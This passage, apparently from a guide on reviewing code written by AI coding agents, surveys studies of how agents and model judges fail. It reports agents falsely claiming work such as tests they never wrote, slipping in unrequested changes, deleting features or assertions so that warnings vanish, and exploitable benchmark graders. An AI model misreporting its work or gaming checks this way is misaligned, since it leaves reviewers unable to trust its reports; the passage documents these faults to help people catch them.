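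A reviewer can't settle every question from the texts and the code. Suppose several employees of one company share an account with the shop. "Their own invoices" could mean the invoices for an employee's own orders or all of the company's. The reviewer should put this to the requester as one concrete question, with the consequence of each answer, because the coding agent could only guess again. The answer belongs in the ticket, where later reviewers will find it. Minor details such as column order don't need a question, because the author can choose and the requester can object later.

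Under the four labels, this change is both missing and tangling. The false claim about the test is a separate finding, because the labels cover only how the change differs from the request, not whether its description is true.

### How often agents misdescribe their changes

In the largest study of this question, the most common fault was claiming work that isn't there, as in the permission test example. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents in public projects. They rated 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, as highly inconsistent with the code.

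With so many pull requests, they relied on a simple formula rather than on reading each one:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope component measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed. The file-type component measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. It has the largest weight because it is the easiest to verify. The task-type component measures whether the wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. The total score ranges from 0 to 1, and a description that scores below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent. The researchers chose this threshold because it best matched the labels that two of them had given to 600 pull requests by hand.

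The formula would probably miss the false claim in the CSV example. The agent mentions a test, and a test file did change, so the file-type component would not lower the score. If the agent had added no test file, that component could fall to 0. With full marks on the other two components, the total would then be 0.60, just low enough to count. The formula can therefore catch a claim about a kind of work that is entirely missing from the change, but not a false claim about what a particular test does.

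On the hand-labelled sample, the formula had a recall of 0.548, so it missed almost half of the clearly misleading descriptions. Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false positives. If both rates held for the full collection, about 550 descriptions, or 2.4%, would be clearly misleading. This estimate is rough because the researchers selected the sample to cover the range of scores, and its rates may not apply to the full collection. They also counted partly accurate descriptions as consistent, which leaves out milder faults.

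They classified the problems in 432 descriptions that they had judged partly or wholly inaccurate. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes that it had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, as the shop's agent did with the timeout, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the others. The accepted ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Much of the difference in acceptance comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent descriptions. Projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234 pull requests. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the study's counts are about 62% for pull requests with inconsistent descriptions and 82% for the others. Inconsistency was still associated with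 rejection after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

None of this shows that maintainers rejected the changes because of the descriptions. Some of these pull requests were evidently announcements of work the agent never delivered, and a project would close those whatever the description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Checking for an empty diff takes almost no effort, so a review stage should do it first.

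### Checking the match automatically

PAIChecker, the system that Wang and colleagues built, compares pull requests with their issues. Its purpose is to find tasks in benchmarks such as SWE-bench where the issue and the pull request behind the tests don't match. Wang and colleagues first examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand and found a mismatch in 68 of them (13.6%). They sorted the mismatches into five patterns, and a task could show more than one:

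| Pattern | What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Defective pull request | The change introduced a bug or solved only part of the problem, and needed a later fix | 30 |
| Scope creep | The change did more than the issue required | 22 |
| Incomplete specification | Later discussion added to the issue or redefined it | 18 |
| Follow-up pull request | The change completed or repaired an earlier one for the same issue | 3 |
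| Unspecified literal | The tests required exact wording that the issue did not contain | 1 |

PAIChecker compares the issue with the pull request description before it reads the code. Wang and colleagues argue that these are easier to compare because both are in ordinary language, whereas the intention behind hundreds of changed lines is hard to infer. Three agents label different patterns of mismatch, each using only the material it needs. A coordinator discards any label that the cited evidence doesn't support, and it can flag a mismatch that fits none of the five patterns. Another agent then reads the code and removes labels that the code contradicts, for instance when an extra feature mentioned in the description was never built.

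The researchers tested PAIChecker on 2,438 tasks from SWE-Gym, which two people had labelled by hand. It correctly identified whether there was a mismatch in 81% to 92% of the tasks, depending on the underlying model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. It identified exactly the right patterns in 71% to 85% of the tasks. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, it classified 85% to 92% correctly, though a system that never reported a mismatch would have scored 76% there.

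These results won't carry over directly to a live review. PAIChecker reports scope creep only if the pull request's text mentions the extra work, and the agent that reads the code can't add labels. It would therefore miss the longer session timeout, which appears only in the diff. To identify a defective pull request, it searches for later pull requests that repaired it, which don't exist yet at the time of review. The two people who labelled its test data agreed far more often than those in Altunhan and colleagues' study, with a kappa of 0.91 on whether there was a mismatch. One likely reason is that a later repair leaves a record that anyone can look up.

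The order of work is still worth copying when checking any claim in the text. But to find unrequested changes, a live reviewer has to start from the diff, because an agent that changes something by accident is unlikely to mention it.

### Should the intent come with the code?

Zhang and Sun argue that a reviewer can't reliably work out the intent from the code, because "Code is a lossy record of intent". A diff shows the result of a working session, but usually not which alternatives the author rejected, which assumptions remained uncertain, or why the author changed course. From the shop's diff alone, nobody could tell whether a user had asked in the chat for longer sessions or the agent had made the change unprompted. Even the missing ownership check might be intentional if the tool is for the shop's own accountants.

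The proposed knowledge-based pull request is for situations where the contributor and the project don't fully trust each other, such as open source or work by outside contractors. The contributor builds and tests a change with a local agent. Another agent condenses the code, the tests and a cleaned version of the chat into a package that records the change's purpose, the evidence for it and the open questions. The contributor confirms the package, and the project decides whether it wants the change. If it does, the project's own agent writes the code from scratch under the project's rules, using the submitted code only as evidence of what the contributor wanted. The new code then goes through ordinary review. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026), prompted by a large number of agent pull requests to Transformers, explores the related idea that maintainers could treat such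 requests as pointers to problems, whether or not the code is usable.

The diagnosis is convincing but somewhat overstated, because the surrounding code reveals some intent. If every other invoice page in the shop shows only the signed-in customer's data, a reviewer can be fairly sure that the export should too. But existing code is a much poorer guide to the purpose and limits of a new request.

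The full workflow has little evidence behind it so far. Zhang and Sun tried it in a small simulation with seven merged pull requests, and they don't claim that it has reduced anyone's work. They consider its added stages too heavy for small fixes. It also doesn't remove the circularity, because an agent that misread the request may carry the misreading into the package, and the contributor has to notice. Most teams could start more simply by attaching the original request, the user's later corrections and the confirmed criteria to each pull request, which would give the reviewer most of what the CSV check needs.

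### Which mismatches an agent can repair

After a reviewer finds a mismatch, a team may want the coding agent to fix it and resubmit. The agent can add missing behaviour only if someone has specified it. The ticket did specify the ownership check, but the agent overlooked the two words that required it. The reviewer can quote those words, and the agent can then filter by the signed-in customer and add the permission test it had claimed to have written. The timeout is easier to fix because the agent only has to restore the old value.

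The shared company account is different because supporting it requires a decision about whose invoices each employee may see. If the reviewer reports that the export doesn't handle such accounts and the agent "fixes" this, the agent has to guess, and it will probably write a test for its guess. The guess then looks like a requirement, and the test will fail if somebody later implements what the company wanted. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites the term "intent debt" for the wider problem, which builds up when a team doesn't write down the reasons for its decisions.

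A team can therefore let the agent repair a mismatch automatically when the finding quotes the requirement that the change violates, or when the repair only removes something unrequested. Other mismatches should go to the requester first. After any repair, the reviewer needs to repeat the whole check, because the repair may introduce new unrequested changes.

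## How well do language models judge whether code meets a requirement?

The conformance check needs a verdict on each criterion, and a language model can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes code that violates the requirement. If nobody else checks the change, the violation becomes an escaped defect, which may be as minor as a misaligned column or as serious as an invoice leak. A false rejection fails code that meets the requirement. It wastes the author's time and can also damage good code, because a coding agent that receives the verdict will probably change the code in response. Neither error rate means much alone, since a model that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance.

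### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both errors on more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They paired each requirement with one correct program and one that contained a known bug. Five models then had to say whether each program met its requirement, without running it. The shortest prompt asked only for yes or no, and a second prompt also asked for an explanation. The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code. These are the results on HumanEval:

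| Model | Correct code rejected, short prompt | Correct code rejected, full prompt | Wrong code accepted, short prompt | Wrong code accepted, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

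The full prompt made every model stricter, and the false rejections it added far outnumbered the false acceptances it removed. One score that combines both errors is the share of correct programs a model accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. A perfect judge scores 100 points and a coin toss 0. On this score, GPT-4o fell from 71 to 27 and Claude from 71 to 63. The other three models also lost points, and the same happened on the other two collections.

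Jin and Chen don't report how many verdicts changed between prompts, but their totals imply a minimum. GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval programs with the short prompt and 120 with the full one, so at least 77 verdicts (47%) changed although the code was identical. On MBPP, rejections rose from 184 to 451, so the verdict changed for at least 267 programs, about half of the correct ones.

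In a real project, the effect on precision depends on how many changes are correct. If 80 of 100 changes meet their requirement, a reviewer with GPT-4o's error rates for the short prompt would reject about 21 of those 80 and nearly all of the 20 bad ones, so about half of its rejections would be false alarms. With the full prompt, it would reject about 59 of the 80, and three quarters of its rejections would be false alarms.

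All three collections contain small, self-contained functions, and most of the models are old. The newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can allow several readings and the "correct" program follows only one. With the full prompt, Claude rejected 36.0% of the correct HumanEval programs in the main experiment but 46.0% in a later baseline, so small differences between models shouldn't count for much.

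### Does asking for reasons do the damage?

With the longer prompts, the model gives its verdict before its explanation, so the experiment can't show whether analysing the code first would help or hurt.

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on correct programs only. Given a short prompt, the models recognised 52% to 78% of the HumanEval programs as correct. GPT-4o's share fell from 52% to 11% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix after the verdict.

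The researchers then tried two prompts that asked for the analysis before the verdict and did not ask for a fix. The first had the model list the obligations in the requirement and check the code against each. The second had it describe what the program should do, then what the code does, and compare the two. Across three models, three collections and two prompts, the share of recognised programs rose in 14 of 18 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. GPT-4o reached 85% on HumanEval with the second prompt, but on MBPP the first prompt lowered its share from 64% to 48%.

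This experiment included no buggy programs, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The new prompts may have made the models more accurate or only more lenient. A team that wants to use such a prompt should also test it on code with known bugs, and should ask the model for a fix in a separate step after the verdict.

### The reasons models give

Jin and Chen (2026) also sorted the reasons behind 4,190 rejections of correct code. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14.1%, it enforced a requirement that nobody had stated. It reported a nonexistent error at the boundary of a range in 13.2% and misread the requirement in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling the model to ignore style would remove few of these false alarms.

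Models that correctly rejected a buggy program often misidentified the cause. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the models' explanations with the known bugs. Depending on the model and the collection, 91% to 100% of the explanations described the symptom correctly, but only 38% to 75% named the right type of bug. Symptoms are easier to describe because "returns wrong results" fits almost any bug. In one digit-counting function, the only mistake was that a loop ran until a number reached 12 instead of 0. The model correctly predicted wrong results but attributed them to missing logic. A coding agent that relied on this explanation might rewrite the function instead of changing one number.

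A model can also reason its way to a false acceptance. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, describe two patches for Django that should print a year as two digits:

```python
# Patch A
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch B
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

For the year 476, both patches seem to return "76", and a model that could read the repository but not run its code concluded that they were equivalent. But patch A crashes, as running it once would have shown, because this file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, not a number. The model's argument is correct for Python's built-in `format` function.

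### Why a failing input is stronger evidence

A counterexample is a specific input for which the code does something the requirement forbids. A reviewer that reports one should give the input, the output it observed when it ran the code, and the words in the requirement that rule out this output. Checking an argument requires the author to repeat the analysis, but they can check a counterexample by running it and reading one sentence of the ticket, regardless of how reliable the model is in general. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) points to an older form of this arrangement, proof-carrying code from 1997, in which an untrusted producer supplies a proof with its program and a small, trusted checker verifies it.

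*Veritas* (2026) audits the programs that grade coding benchmarks. One language model reads a grading program and writes flawed answers that it expects the program to accept. A second model tries to refute each suspected fault. A finding counts as confirmed only after a flawed answer passes the real grader, however convincing the argument for it. For example, the audit confirmed that the graders for 36 of 106 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed.

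Jin and Chen tested a related filter for catching false rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the requirement. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, the filter changed the verdict to an acceptance. If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the filter fell back on the collection's tests and had the model judge again, up to twice.

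With the filter, false rejections averaged over the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while no model's false acceptances rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. A review stage would probably gain less, because the filter had access to the tests that come with each task, which every correct program passes. A reviewer of a new pull request has only the repository's tests and those it writes itself, and either may miss the behaviour in question.

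Running the code doesn't show whether its behavior meets the requirement. If a function crashes on an empty list, the crash is a violation only if the requirement covers empty lists. Without the quoted requirement, the model could invent a condition and then demonstrate that the code breaks it. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the code is right, and neither does passing tests. Some violations can be shown without a failing input. In the CSV change, for example, the diff line that lengthens the session timeout is enough evidence.

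A sensible rule is to block a change for wrong behaviour only if the reviewer has triggered the failure. Otherwise, the reviewer can raise the possible problem as a question.

### What a formal specification adds

Tests and counterexamples cover one input at a time. A formal specification states in mathematical terms which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct for each of them. A program called a verifier can then check a proof that the code gives a correct output for every valid input. For the CSV export, a first attempt might be:

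- for every invoice *i* in the file, owner(*i*) = the signed-in customer

A proof of this statement would rule out the leak for all customers, including those that no test mentions. But code that always exports an empty file also satisfies it, because an empty file contains nobody else's invoices. The specification needs a second statement:

- for every invoice *i* with owner(*i*) = the signed-in customer, *i* is in the file

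The proof guarantees that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification expresses what the requester meant. Let *I* be the set of input and output pairs the requester would accept, and *F* the set the formal specification accepts. The specification is sound if *F* ⊆ *I* and complete if *I* ⊆ *F*. The verifier can certify wrong code if the specification is unsound, and reject correct code if it is incomplete.

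In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models translate ordinary descriptions into formal specifications. They used 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. To find mistakes, they ran each specification on the contest's tests and on inputs competitors had written to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8%.

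One problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that required only that at least one of the numbers be odd. This accepts 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3, so a verifier could have certified a program that printed this pair. Writing the specification can be harder than writing the code. Agarwal and colleagues were able to test the model's ordinary Python solutions to 187 of the problems for which its specification was wrong, and 153 of these solutions were correct.

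They then asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications. Of the 527 that compiled, 191 had failed at least one test and 336 had passed them all. The model accepted 49 of the 191 and rejected 26 of the 336:

- false acceptance rate = 49 / 191 = 25.7%
- false rejection rate = 26 / 336 = 7.7%

The second rate may be slightly too high, because some of the 26 specifications could contain mistakes that the tests missed. Even so, the pattern is the opposite of that on short functions, where false rejections were the main error. The models and tasks differ, but a likely reason is that Jin and Chen used bugs from existing collections, whereas the wrong specifications here contained mistakes that the same model had missed while writing them. A team that uses one model to write and review its code is closer to the second situation, so it should worry more about false acceptances than the results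 on short functions suggest.

### From short functions to large repositories

In a large repository, whether a change meets its requirement may depend on code far from the diff, as with Django's `format`. Ugare and Chandra tested such judgments on 200 patches from a coding agent, half of them correct. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, could not run the project's code. It was right in 86% of cases from a single prompt containing only the problem, the agent's patch and the reference solution. When it could also search the repository and read the tests, it was right in 87%. With a template that required it to trace what each test would do before reaching a conclusion, it was right in 93%.

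On 170 harder pairs of patches, the model wrongly called 22% of equivalent pairs different without the template and 7% with it, but the template almost tripled the number of steps. Asking for explanations had increased false rejections on short functions. The template, which asks for evidence, may have done better because it puts the analysis before the verdict. The model also had an easier task than a reviewer, because comparing a patch with a known solution takes less interpretation than comparing it with a ticket.

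*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used newer models and a more realistic task. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged patches from 35 coding agents for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, given only the issue and the patch. The benchmark's recorded test results served as the correct answers.

Judges falsely accepted more patches as the coding agents became more capable, even when Li compared failed patches for the same task. A follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern. A strong agent's failed patch probably looks more like a correct one, and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that judges that don't run code can respond to surface features such as style. But the benchmark's tests reject some correct patches, and if strong agents write more of those, some of the apparent false acceptances may be correct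 judgments. The disputed patches have not yet had human review. In a separate randomised test, showing the judges the coding agent's closing message did not measurably increase false acceptances.

Choosing between several patches for one task is also difficult. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, picked one of three patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. Random choice would have solved 76.1% of the tasks and perfect choice 84.4%. The model's choices solved 78.2%, about a quarter of the way from random to perfect.

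A team that measures its judge's error rates once can't rely on them after it upgrades the coding agent. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. The team can then estimate the true share of correct patches from the share that the judge accepts:

correct share = (accepted share − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30)

If 60% of the new agent's patches are correct but the judge now accepts 40% of the wrong ones, it accepts 67% overall, and the formula estimates that 67% are correct instead of 60%. The extra false acceptances raised the judge's overall acceptance rate by only 4 points, but the division in the formula turns this into a 7-point error. On the benchmark, Li found that reusing the judge's error rates from the old agent's patches raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li recommends instead checking a sample of both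 versions' current output against a trusted result.

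## What must a review check that the request never mentions?

A change could meet all three acceptance criteria in the shop's ticket for the CSV export and still do harm. It could make the export take ten minutes for a customer with 20,000 invoices, add a package whose licence the shop can't accept, or break another page that uses the same code. The ticket doesn't mention these requirements because everyone assumes them. Deterministic tools, which always give the same result for the same code, can check part of each assumption. A person or a language model has to judge the rest.

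| Unstated requirement | What can go wrong | What a tool can catch | What is left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The export reveals private data or lets an attacker run commands | Static analysers such as CodeQL and Bandit find known dangerous patterns | Who may see which data |
| Speed | The export is too slow for large customers | A benchmark on the old and new code shows slowdowns at the sizes it covers | Which sizes matter, and whether a gain is worth more complicated code |
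| Maintainability | The change is hard to follow or duplicates existing code | Linters such as Pylint flag unused imports and overly complex functions | Whether the design suits the project |
| Compatibility | Other code still calls a changed function in the old way | Compilers, type checkers and existing tests find many broken calls | Which outside users rely on the old behaviour |
| Dependencies and licences | A new package has a known vulnerability or a conflicting licence | Dependency and licence scanners compare packages with published lists | Whether the project needs the package and can trust its publisher |
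| Project rules | A web page queries the database directly, although the project forbids it | Build settings and custom analyser rules enforce what somebody has encoded | Unwritten rules and sensible exceptions |

A reviewer that looks for unstated requirements can easily invent them, as models sometimes did in Jin and Chen's experiments. A finding that a change breaks an unstated requirement therefore needs a basis outside the ticket. The reviewer can cite a written rule or a licence, show that the old version behaved differently, measure a slowdown or demonstrate an attack.

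### New packages and old callers

A dependency scanner reads the files that list a project's packages, then compares each name and version with a database of known vulnerabilities. Dependabot, GitHub's scanner, works this way. It can't warn about a vulnerability that nobody has published.

GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code also recommends checking that each new package exists and has active maintainers, because models sometimes invent package names. An attacker could register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, which the guide describes as a theoretical attack. The package would then exist, so the reviewer must also check who publishes it. For licences, the guide gives the example of adding AGPL code to an MIT-licensed project. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to give its users the source code, while the MIT licence allows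 almost any use, including in closed products.

Compatibility is easiest to check within one repository. In a language such as Java or Rust, the compiler finds calls that no longer match a function, while in Python a linter or a test has to find them. No tool in the repository can list the customers who import the shop's files into their own accounting software, so someone has to judge whether a renamed column would cause them trouble.

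### Working code that isn't secure

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents write secure code when nobody asks for it. They collected 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and had six coding agents rewrite it from a description that never mentions security. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the program. Hidden tests checked whether the resulting code worked and replayed an attack on it.

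The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. It was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks for the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, and in 16.4% to 24.7% for the others. In one task, an agent using Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded files. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code read the files with a loader that creates any type of object specified in the file, and it failed all four security tests.

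A static analyser with a rule about that loader could flag it, but other flaws have no pattern to search for. When the risk was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, 34.3% of attempts were working and secure. The figure was 2.4% when an attacker could make the server contact an address of their choice, and 0.7% when the program could expose private information. According to the researchers, this is because careful programming already includes a bounds check, whereas the code doesn't show which data a response may reveal.

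They also added one sentence to every request, asking for secure code. This raised the share of results that both worked and were secure by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models tested, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share, at 46.2%. The sentence barely helped with exposed information or forged server requests. A reviewer told only to look for security problems may miss the same things, so a team should probably ask it narrower questions, such as who may use this page and which fields it may return. The specification or the requester has to supply the answers.

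These percentages don't describe everyday code, because the researchers chose places where developers had already made a security mistake and, for most of them, favoured difficult cases. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six tested and helped write the tests, though it ranked in the middle. The benchmark also has no human baseline, which *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes as typical of security benchmarks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that user studies of programmers with AI assistants have reached partly conflicting conclusions. So it is still unclear whether agents write less secure code than people do. There is much stronger evidence that working code is often insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, BaxBench, attacks succeeded on about half of the correct programs.

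Security-related changes can be flawed too. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 submitted by agents. Recurring weaknesses included search patterns that run very slowly on certain inputs and file paths that reach outside the intended folder. Projects merged many of the flawed changes.

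Coding agents can copy flaws from a project's existing code, which usually helps a reviewer learn the project's habits. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. When the similar code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Telling agents to follow the repository's style widened the gap, and warning them not to copy bugs narrowed it without closing it. "Secure" here means only that the project built and one known attack failed. In web applications where the neighbouring programs were only examples, insecure ones lowered the share by just 3.4 points compared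 with having none.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate security review can therefore catch much of what the same model missed while writing. The figure covers only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such a review would raise. A reviewer also shouldn't accept "the rest of the project does it this way" as a defence. If a new flaw was copied from existing code, somebody needs to fix the original too, or the next agent may copy it.

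### Performance fixes that nobody measured

Pull requests meant to improve speed rarely include tests that measure it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 1,262 performance fixes that agents had submitted to 582 public repositories. Only 11% included a performance test or a benchmark.

The researchers then took 30 merged fixes and built the code from before and after each one. They ran both versions at three workload sizes, 12 times each, alternating between the two. A fix succeeded if it reduced the median running time at the largest size by at least 5%, the difference was statistically significant, and the gain matched or exceeded any figure claimed in the pull request. Of the 30 fixes, 18 succeeded. Three made the code faster but by less than claimed, six fell short of a 5% gain, and three made the code slower.

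The result also depended on the workload. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes. In the Java library java-util, an agent replaced a scan through a list of keys with a binary search. The new code was 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's test, but 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys. A benchmark can measure both cases, but someone who knows the users has to decide which one matters.

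The new code used binary search, which works only on sorted data, so it could miss a key that a program had inserted in descending order. The project later fixed this. Qi and colleagues found such side effects by generating tests for the changed lines and comparing the two versions' outputs. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new code made a functional change that the description didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs within the function's intended use. For example, one fix to a permission system could deny a user a right that the user's role should have inherited.

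The tests that came with the fixes gave little protection. In 17 of the 28 cases where they ran on the old code, they also passed. Some tests set a time limit, but a generous limit is nearly useless. In a pull request for the build tool Rsbuild, the new test allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken about 41 microseconds before the fix, so it would fail only if the operation became more than 2,000 times slower than in the old code.

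The sample was small, and the researchers chose fixes that they could build and run in isolation. Such fixes tend to be minor changes whose gains disappear easily, so the true share of fixes that produce a gain may be higher. The study also didn't run a matching test of fixes written by people. Still, the method is simple enough for a review stage to copy. The reviewer would run the CSV export several times for a typical customer and several times for the shop's largest one. If the change replaces an older export, the reviewer would time both versions and compare the files they produce.

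### Tidier code and vanishing warnings

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, so ordinary tests can at best show that it broke nothing. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 pull requests in which agents had refactored Python code. Projects merged 322 of them (73.5%). The researchers ran the linter Pylint and the security analyser Bandit on the modified files before and after each change.

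Of the 239 merged pull requests with usable Pylint results, 129 introduced new warnings, although 73 of these also removed old ones. Bandit reported new findings in 27 merged pull requests. In some of these, the researchers saw no automated security check and no discussion by reviewers. Most of the new Pylint warnings were minor, most often about overlong lines and missing documentation. Blocking every merge that adds a warning would mostly delay changes because of line length. But there were also 157 reports of undefined variables, which can crash a program, so a team should choose which warnings may block a merge.

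A drop in warnings is weak evidence of improvement. Almukhtar and colleagues looked at 100 cases with especially large drops and found that the most common operation behind them was deleting code, with 42 occurrences. Warnings can also move to another file with the code, or a comment can suppress them in the linter.

Python's `assert` statement shows why the method matters. It stops the program if a condition is false, but Python skips it when running in optimised mode, so Bandit warns against relying on it. An agent can remove the warning in two ways:

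```python
# Original code: Bandit reports a warning
assert invoice.owner == user
send(invoice)

# Repair A: no warning, and no check
send(invoice)

# Repair B: no warning, and the check always runs
if invoice.owner != user:
    raise PermissionError()
send(invoice)
```

Bandit accepts both deleting the assertion and replacing it with a permanent check, but deleting it brings back the invoice leak. In the sample, agents deleted an assertion 16 times and replaced one with a permanent check 4 times. Deleting an assertion is harmless if it was redundant, so a reviewer has to find out what each deleted assertion protected.

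The researchers also used a machine-learning tool to rate code quality, and it rated maintainability as improved in only 14.9% of 747 commits. Many of the others were small changes, such as renaming a variable, which may help a reader without affecting the rating. The study didn't compare these commits with human ones, so it can't show whether people would have done better. It still takes judgment to decide whether a change makes the code easier to work on, and the maintainers who reviewed benchmark patches rejected many that worked because their quality was poor.

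### Project rules and automatic repairs

Many project rules exist only in a contributor guide or in the maintainers' heads. A typical rule is that code for storing data must not depend on code for web pages. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects, most of them violations of such rules, in 25 pull requests to copies of ten open-source projects. Together, nine free static-analysis tools with standard settings found 8 of the 31. Rust's compiler and linter found 6 of those 8, partly because some projects had written their rules into the build settings.

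CodeAssure, a commercial checker made by Wynter's company, detected all 31 defects, though some only in part. Its configuration contained each project's rules, including the types of rule the defects violated. The result therefore shows the value of writing the rules down, not that CodeAssure is better than the free tools.

Wynter then had three Claude models repair the defects, with five runs per pull request. In one setup, the agents had to review the change themselves and fix any problems it had introduced. In the other, they received the checker's findings and had to fix those. With the findings, the share of runs that ended in a repair that compiled and kept the feature rose from 26% to 69% for Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1.

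Some agents removed the defect by removing the feature. In the shop example, an agent would do this by deleting the export after learning of the invoice leak. Working alone, Fable, the largest model, removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. If Wynter had counted every run that removed the defect as a success, Fable's success rate would have been 80% instead of 45%. With the checker, which has a special test for deleted files, the number of runs that removed the feature fell to 0, 2 and 7, respectively. When Wynter turned that test off but kept the checker's other findings, the counts rose to 17, 29 and 19.

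Other repairs failed less visibly. Wynter built and inspected 851 repairs that had passed an initial automatic check of the code. Fifty did not compile, and the agents could not have noticed because they had no compiler. Another 21 kept the file but removed the new behaviour, for example by deleting a validation step instead of moving it to where the rules allowed it. Four contained only placeholder code.

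A finding can also be incomplete. One pull request added a required parameter to a shared function but did not update four existing calls. The checker reported only one of them, while Pylint, one of the free tools, found all four. In four of its five runs with the checker, Haiku fixed only the reported call, although it had fixed the whole defect in every run without the checker. Sonnet and Fable gave the parameter a default value, which made all four calls valid again.

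Every automatic repair therefore needs its own review, with the original finding added to the acceptance criteria. The reviewer should also rerun the build, the tests and the static analysis, check how the repair removed the finding, and search for the same fault elsewhere. In the shop, a repair of the invoice leak passes only if Bob can no longer export Alice's invoices and Alice can still export her own.

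Repairs can also damage correct changes. Wynter's experiment included five correct pull requests. Working alone, Haiku made needless edits in 64% of runs, Sonnet in 100% and Fable in 80%, and in the remaining 20% Fable deleted the feature. When the checker reported nothing, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. The different instructions may explain much of this difference, since an agent told to fix any problems may assume that there are some. In a third setup, Haiku and Sonnet received comments from GitHub Copilot's code review in its default configuration, and each edited correct code in 12 of 15 runs. A team can avoid many of these edits by starting a repair only for a specific finding that somebody can check, and by telling the agent that it may leave the code unchanged.

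## How does an automated reviewer find defects, and how often is it right?

Suppose the shop's next ticket reads "The order page shows totals in cents. Show euros instead." The coding agent changes one function, and all the tests pass:

```diff
  def order_total(order):
-     return sum(i.price_cents * i.quantity for i in order.items)
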